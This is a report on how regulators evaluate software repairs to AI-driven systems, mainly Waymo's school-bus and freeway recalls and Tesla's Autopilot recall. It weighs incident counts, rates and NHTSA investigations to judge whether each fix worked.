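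The AI Act lists cars and aircraft separately, so its high-risk requirements don't apply to them directly. A carmaker that repairs a driving network deals with the type-approval authority and doesn't need a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

### Does a proof count for more than test results?

These rules don't give a proof more weight than test results, and some make it hard for a proof to count at all. The FDA's guidance calls for "performance metrics, pre-defined acceptance criteria, and statistical tests" and doesn't mention mathematical proof. It also requires companies to keep test data separate from the data they use to change the model. If the X-ray company uses a guaranteed method to correct the model's errors on 50 reported images, the proof covers exactly those 50, and they can't be part of the test because the company used them for the repair.

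This is the right rule for measuring generalization, but the company can still add a separate criterion to its plan that no later update may misread any of the 50 images.

Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to confirm that an update has passed "verification and validation procedures", without specifying which ones. The rules for self-driving vehicles leave more room for proofs because they are built around a safety case. A proof that a braking guard always leaves enough distance to stop would be a strong part of that case. The manufacturer would still have to test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* highlights the demand for "credible testing" with virtual tools.

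The AI Act is the most explicit about tests. Article 9 requires companies to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A lender could prove that its repaired model treats each of 100 listed applicants the same as otherwise identical applicants of other ages, but it would still have to measure how often the model errs on everyone else. The Act doesn't forbid the lender from also submitting the proof, but it doesn't specify how much weight an assessor should give it.

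A proof may be more useful for showing what a repair did not change. If a company could prove that its patch changes the output only for a narrow set of inputs, it could argue strongly that the patch doesn't affect an approved function in a car, or compliance with the AI Act on other inputs. REASSURE's local patches come close to this for small networks with a few numerical inputs. No current practical method provides such a proof for an X-ray classifier, so the company has to compare the old and new versions on as many images as it can get.

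## Checking a released fix: robotaxi recalls in the United States

An American carmaker can install a software repair without prior approval. It reports the defect and the remedy to NHTSA, which can later investigate whether the remedy worked. Much of the evidence about a fix therefore comes from public roads after its release.

### How a recall works

A recall starts with a Part 573 report, named after the federal regulation that requires it. In it, the manufacturer describes the defect, gives the number of affected vehicles, explains the remedy and lists the events that led to the decision to recall. NHTSA publishes these details and sends an acknowledgment, which is not an approval. When it acknowledged Waymo's first freeway recall, NHTSA (2026) asked the company only to check that the published information matched its records. Waymo was still developing the remedy at that point, as it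 was when it filed the flooded-road recall.

A company can also finish a repair before it files the recall. In November 2026, Waymo finished an update that helps its cars obey police officers directing traffic, and it filed the recall 13 days later, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

After filing a recall, the manufacturer reports every quarter how many vehicles have the remedy. A vehicle counts as remedied once it has the new software, whether or not the software works.

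NHTSA usually begins an investigation with a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis. If it doubts the remedy of an existing recall, it can open a recall query. Its investigators then send the company a list of questions. A company that fails to answer can face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). A recall query can end with a demand for a new or broader recall.

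An open query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and the agency sometimes closes an investigation without requesting any action. In July 2026 it ended a four-year-old preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had seen little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

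### The school-bus fix

Waymo's August 2025 prediction software made some cars continue past stopped school buses to get out of the buses' way. It was on most of the fleet by mid-September.

Waymo found the first known case on September 22 through its own monitoring, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the press and opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

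Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents. On October 30 a company committee decided to release a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule. Waymo reports that the hotfix passed validation but doesn't describe the tests. The company installed the hotfix in stages from November 5 to 17.

In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated November 20, the school district's lawyers told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed 19 school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five of these violations came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place, and in one of the five a student was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

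Those five violations are weak evidence for that conclusion because the cars involved may not have had the update yet. The videos of all 19 violations date from November 14 or earlier, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo was still installing the update then.

This can't explain later violations. A district official told Fox Business that on December 1 a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for almost a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). Waymo's recall report, filed nine days after the incident, doesn't mention it. The report counts only the 12 citations that Waymo had traced to the prediction change, the last from November 14.

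The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). If schools were closed for about three of the eight weeks after the update, the old rate would have produced about eight more violations, but there were five. If the fix had done nothing, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of five or fewer. The district's figures are equally compatible with a fix that halved the problem.

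### Most incidents came after the fix

NHTSA opened its recall query on November 6, 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, but it treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

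Because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it, most incidents could have come after the fix even if they became less frequent. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the fix and 21 in the roughly 35 school weeks since. The weekly rate would have fallen by about 60%.

Waymo's defense makes this favorable reading less likely. The company says it has made significant improvements and has received no school-bus citations since March, a statement also reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). If citations track incidents well, nearly all of the later incidents must have happened between mid-November and March, in about 12 to 15 school weeks. Then 21 incidents would mean that the rate hardly changed after the November fix and that a later improvement made the difference. Waymo may well have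 solved the problem by now, but that would not show that the remedy in its recall report worked.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. The recall report gives no figures for how often human drivers or Waymo's cars do this.

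The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes a January 12 incident at an Austin bus stop in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, but it later drove past. Four human drivers passed the bus before the Waymo did, and another followed it.

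A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers requires the share of stopped school buses that each group passes. If Waymo's cars pass 5 of the 2,000 stopped buses they meet and human drivers pass 50 of 10,000, Waymo's rate is half as high. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered, which would supply the denominator for Waymo's rate. To calculate the human rate, someone would have to count the drivers who stopped as well as those who didn't.

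The school district wanted more than a favorable comparison, so it asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law. No known repair method could have guaranteed that. The restriction would have come close, because a car that isn't operating can't pass a bus, but Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service every school day.

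Waymo refused. If its cars really do pass fewer buses than human drivers, taking them off the road could have increased violations, because some passengers would have switched to cars driven by people. But Waymo asked the district to accept this argument without figures while children were crossing in front of its cars. After the December 1 violation, it should at least have kept its cars off streets with bus stops during those hours until it knew the cause.

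### The freeway fix

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on April 11, 2026, and five more on April 19 drove past signs closing a ramp and entered freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations respond to planned closures. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

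In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars may have either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. All 3,871 vehicles had the update by June 29. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognizing construction zones, give those zones higher priority, and slow a car down when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for its remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

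*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents. The three cars on November 9 drove into a construction zone on Highway 101. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic to form a roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

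California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest construction-zone incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere and filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall's only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to provide sufficient evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

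These 11 incidents show that the June update didn't eliminate the hazard, but they don't show how much the update reduced it. The first recall report lists 13 incidents, but they are probably not independent because they happened on only three days. It makes more sense to count the closures the fleet encountered and how many of those at least one car got through.

The 11 incidents start on October 1, more than three months after Waymo returned to the freeways. Either earlier incidents are missing from the record, or there were none and a regulator who had reviewed the fix after three months would have approved it.

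### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million cars with Autopilot, accepting that the system's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse.

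The remedy had five parts, including larger warnings, closer monitoring of drivers just after they switched Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. NHTSA opened a query into the remedy on April 25, 2024, less than five months after the recall. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

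The 20 crashes included all three types that NHTSA had identified before the recall, so the remedy didn't completely prevent any of the three. In nine crashes, the car hit something in its path. In six, it lost control on a slippery road, and in five, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. Nobody can tell whether there would have been more or fewer crashes if there had been no remedy without knowing how many miles were driven.

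In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA required Tesla to report how far its cars drove on Autopilot each week, with and without the remedy. Both groups of cars would be on the road in the same weeks, so bad weather or holiday traffic would affect them alike. However, owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers, which would bias the comparison.

The agency's test center could test the update without waiting for crashes. It covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. This is the most useful evidence in the case because it compares the old and new versions under the same conditions, but it applies only to the warnings when the camera is covered.

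Drivers could also undo part of the repair. One change let them start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, so that accidentally turning the wheel would switch off the whole system and not just the steering. On cars already sold, owners had to find this option in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving. Waymo's fixes at least don't depend on the customer, because Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them within two weeks.

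By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled Teslas (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure the update's effect on crashes. NHTSA does not seem to have published a decision on the query.

### When later incidents have another cause

The January 12 incident in Austin had a different cause from the one in Waymo's recall report. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. New prediction software can't correct a wrong answer from a person. Waymo would have to train its assistants better, show them a clearer picture, or keep the car waiting whenever its software detects a possible school bus.

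Some of the violations before the fix probably had other causes. Waymo traced 12 citations to the prediction change, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among them. Waymo may not have finished investigating these. But some may have happened before the new software reached most of the fleet, and a fix for that software would not have prevented them.

Describing a defect too narrowly in a recall report has the same effect as writing too narrow a specification. Waymo built its remedy around one reason its cars drove past school buses, but parents care whether a car drives past one for any reason. A reviewer should ask for the cause and software version of every later incident, as NHTSA did in its December 2025 request. If the old cause recurs, the patch failed, and if the causes are new, the company needs to look for a more general weakness.

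The school-bus and freeway faults may have a common cause. In the school-bus case, the software prioritized avoiding obstruction over staying put, and in some of the freeway incidents, it prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of a construction zone. Both look like failures to rank competing goals correctly. If so, fixing one pair of goals at a time will leave others for the public to discover. Waymo hasn't said that the two faults are related, and the second freeway recall may turn out to have another cause.

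### Fleet growth and missing reports

Waymo's December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles and its latest recalls cover 4,488, although the December figure includes only one generation of its system. A larger fleet encounters more buses, so the number of incidents can rise even as each car gets safer. In October, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles. If it does, the total number of incidents would be slightly higher than it is today, even with a fix that prevents three quarters of the incidents per car.

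Miles driven are a better measure than the number of cars, but still crude for this fault, because a car driving at midnight meets no school buses. The best measure is the number of encounters with stopped school buses, which Waymo can estimate from its own recordings.

The number of known incidents also depends on how closely violations are monitored. Austin has had cameras on all its school buses since 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The cameras automatically send suspected violations to a contractor, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Atlanta's schools recorded only six violations, but the cities may differ in the number of Waymos, buses and cameras, so the lower count doesn't show that the cars drove better there. For the same reason,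 "no citations since March" is reassuring only where a violation would have led to a citation.

Waymo has recordings from every city, but an automatic search of them for illegal passes may miss an incident if the car, or the assistant who answers its question, wrongly decides that a bus has no active signals. An independent check would compare the company's count with the violations recorded by bus cameras in Austin. If, for example, those cameras had recorded 20 violations and Waymo had found only 15 of them, its count for other cities would probably be too low as well.

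Even footage takes time to arrive. Austin's lawyers learned of three of the 19 violations only after November 18, at least four days after they happened.

### No number to check

Neither the school-bus report nor the first freeway report includes an estimate of how much the remedy would reduce incidents. Waymo wrote that the freeway update would "improve" recognition of construction zones and prioritize them "more appropriately". NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had calculated how effective parts of its remedy would be, but only after the crashes had raised doubts. Requiring that figure in the recall report would be much more useful.

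If Waymo had claimed in December 2025 that its fix would reduce illegal passes of school buses by 90%, whatever their cause, the Austin school district's figures would have refuted the claim nearly ten months before NHTSA opened its query. Austin had 1.5 violations a week before the fix, so a 90% reduction would have meant about 0.8 in the five or so school weeks up to mid-January, but the district reported five. If the claim had been true, the chance of that many would have been about 0.1%, unless the cars were meeting far more buses than before.
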